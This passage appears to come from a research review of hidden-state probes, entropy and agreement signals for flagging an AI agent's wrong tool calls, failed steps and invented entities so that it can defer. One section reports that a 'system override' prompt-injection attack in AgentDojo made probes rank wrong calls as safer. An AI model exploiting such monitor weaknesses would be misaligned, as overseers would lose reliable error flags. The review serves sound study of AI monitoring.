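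The test on real models used a simpler version, with a constant threshold and a logistic regression on running averages of three signals: token entropy, the log-probability of the chosen token, and the gap between the top two tokens. Shaikh lists a probe's output as another possible signal but does not test hidden states. A 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to 257 programming tasks and could hand over to a 7-billion-parameter one. The AUROC of the estimate rose from 0.51 at the start of the answer to 0.76 at the end. The system handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer. It solved 74.7% of all tasks, compared with 62.3% for the small model alone. To reach 75%, a system that waited for complete answers before deciding used 41% more tokens than the small model alone, while one that handed over partway used 2% fewer.

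These counts treat tokens from both models equally, although a token from the larger model takes nearly five times as much computation. Handing over therefore still uses more compute than running the small model alone. The larger model also failed on 43 of the small model's 97 failures, so no handover could fix those. A probe might help with confident errors, which Shaikh identifies as the main weakness of token-based signals, but it would need to be tested under the same rule.

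### Wrong tool calls

Many of an agent's actions are tool calls, which are structured requests that name a function in another program and supply its arguments. A benchmark can check each call against a reference, so a developer can get a label for each call without waiting for the run to end.

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, collected 750 tool calls from each of 18 models and fitted linear probes to the hidden state at each call's last token. They dropped models that were wrong too often. For most of the rest, the AUROC was above 0.80 at most layers, and it averaged about 0.06 higher for 70-billion-parameter models than for 8-billion-parameter ones. Probes trained on some types of error, such as wrong values and missing arguments, often had an AUROC above 0.75 on other types, such as invented tool names.

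Yeats and colleagues did not test any alternatives to probes, so their results show that hidden states contain a signal but not that an operator needs a probe to get it. The mix of programming languages may also explain much of the probes' performance. Llama-3.3-70B got about 96% of the Python calls right, but only 58% of the Java calls and 76% of the JavaScript calls. A rule that flags every Java and JavaScript call would catch 54 of the model's 79 errors and flag 96 of its 671 correct calls, for an AUROC of 0.77. For Qwen3-8B, the same rule would score 0.78. Measuring the probes' AUROC within each programming language would show how much they add to this rule.

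False alarms are a serious problem at this level of accuracy. With thresholds that caught 90% of wrong calls, the probes also flagged about 34% of correct calls for the 70-billion-parameter models and 50% to 60% for the smaller ones. If false alarms were independent, a 34% rate would produce at least one in 98% of runs with ten calls, all correct.

Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, did test output-only rules. They trained a small neural network on last-layer hidden states from the function name, the arguments and the end of the call. The rival rules ran the agent three times and checked whether the calls agreed. The probe needs only one run, but it was less accurate for all three models:

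| Model | Probe accuracy | Agreement accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.74 | 0.94 |

Accuracy is a poor measure when errors are rare. The agreement rule caught only 45% of Qwen's wrong calls. Its results imply that about 11% of Qwen's calls were wrong, so a rule that approved every call would be right about 89% of the time. That is more often than the probe, if both were tested on the same mixture of calls.

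Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, compared AUROCs on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. They trained probes on ordinary runs and tested them on new tasks, without an attack and under three kinds of attack. The table shows the results without an attack and under "system override", the attack that reduced the probes' performance most.

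| Model | Condition | Probe | Token entropy of the call | Disagreement among four samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash 9B | no attack | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.650 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash 9B | system override | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no attack | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.704 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | system override | 0.575 | 0.782 | 0.645 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | no attack | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.677 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | system override | 0.431 | 0.758 | 0.730 |

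Token entropy beat the probe in every row, but only the differences for Qwen2.5-14B under system override remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In that setting, the probe ranked wrong calls as slightly safer than right ones.

The design puts the probe at a disadvantage. The probe read the prefill state, before the model wrote the call, while entropy came from the call itself. It also used the last layer, where probes often do worse. There were only about 340 training examples per model, and Bhandari and Lingthep split these further by fitting separate probes for different steps. The comparison also leaves out 311 cases in which the model should have called a tool but did not. A prefill probe can score these cases, but token entropy cannot because there is no call to measure. The results are good evidence against relying on this simple kind of probe, but a probe on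 a middle layer at the end of the call could do better.

Unlike these three experiments, *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with self-report, but its probes predicted what kind of tool a request needs, not whether the call will be wrong. The prefill probes identified whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs processing, and whether it changes anything in the world. They got all three right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests. The models did much worse when asked to classify the same requests after seeing four examples, though the comparison favors the probes, which learned from 1,600 labeled requests. On requests with misleading wording, the probes also beat the best text-based classifier, trained on the same data, by 20 to 24 percentage points. An operator could use such a probe to defer more readily when a request would change something,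 such as a booking or a payment.

### Finding the step that went wrong

A person who takes over a failed run needs to know where it went wrong. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to find the earliest step that caused a failure. They had a separate judge model read the transcript and fitted the probes to the judge's hidden state at the end of each step. The method therefore needs no access to the agents' own hidden states, and its success doesn't show that those states encode the mistake.

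The judges had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On transcripts that averaged nine steps, the probes picked the right step in 37% to 48% of cases, while the best of three prompts for each judge did so in 11% to 24%. On transcripts that averaged 29 steps, the ranges were 18% to 29% for the probes and 4% to 18% for the prompts. Large commercial models given only a prompt did about as well as the probes or better. GPT-5.6 Terra reached 52% on the shorter transcripts, and Opus 4.8 reached 39% on the longer ones.

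The percentages imply test sets of only 63 and 28 transcripts. The probes were also trained on labeled failures, so they could pick up regularities such as mistakes tending to come early. Always choosing the most common position would be a useful baseline. The method is untested as a deferral signal because every transcript came from a run that had already failed. It could still help train one by providing a label for each step in place of the outcome of the whole run.

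### Invented details in long texts

A long answer raises similar problems even when the model takes no actions, because an otherwise correct paragraph can contain an invented citation. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token as the model writes. The probes target invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, which are easier to locate in a text than false claims.

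Claude 4 Sonnet produced the labels by searching the web for each entity in an answer. An entity counted as invented if the search found it unsupported or found too little information, so some obscure but real entities probably got the wrong label. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 labels. In a test with planted errors, the procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

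An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. Early in training, the probe learns from every token separately. Later, it learns increasingly from the highest-scoring token, because the error in a phrase such as "born in 2002" may be only in the last digits. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The last column shows results with LoRA adapters added to the acting model.

| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
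|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical answers | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The linear probe outperformed these output-only signals by the most on long answers. Its lead was less consistent on short ones. For example, token entropy scored 0.938 for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, while the linear probe scored 0.918. The probes were trained on about 25,000 labeled answers and the output-only signals needed no training, so a trained text classifier would be a harder test. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that neural-network probes improve on linear ones for this kind of token-by-token detection.

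Probes trained on long answers also worked well on short ones, with an AUROC less than 0.05 below that of probes trained on short answers. On long answers, probes trained on short ones stayed about 0.10 behind those trained on long ones, however many examples they had. A developer therefore can't replace labeled long texts with trivia questions. Probes also worked on text written by other models, usually with a loss of only 0.02 to 0.04. This suggests that much of the signal is in the text, or in information about it that any capable model encodes, rather than in the state of the model that wrote it.

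The linear probe caught 65% of the invented entities in long factual answers by Llama-3.3-70B, at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of real ones. In an answer with 40 real entities and 10 invented ones, it would flag about four of the real ones and six or seven of the invented ones. Those flags could help a reader who checks the flagged entities. But a system that withheld the whole answer at the first flag would almost never deliver a long one. If the flags were independent, even an answer with 40 real entities and no invented ones would have only about a 1.5% chance of getting through.

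Obeso and colleagues tested a system on short factual questions that ends the model's answer with "I don't know" as soon as the probe scores one token above a threshold. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised that accuracy, but meaningfully reducing invented answers meant losing about half of the correct ones. They consider this loss too large for practical use. However, their system only abstained, and deferring to a person or a stronger model could recover some of the correct answers it withheld.
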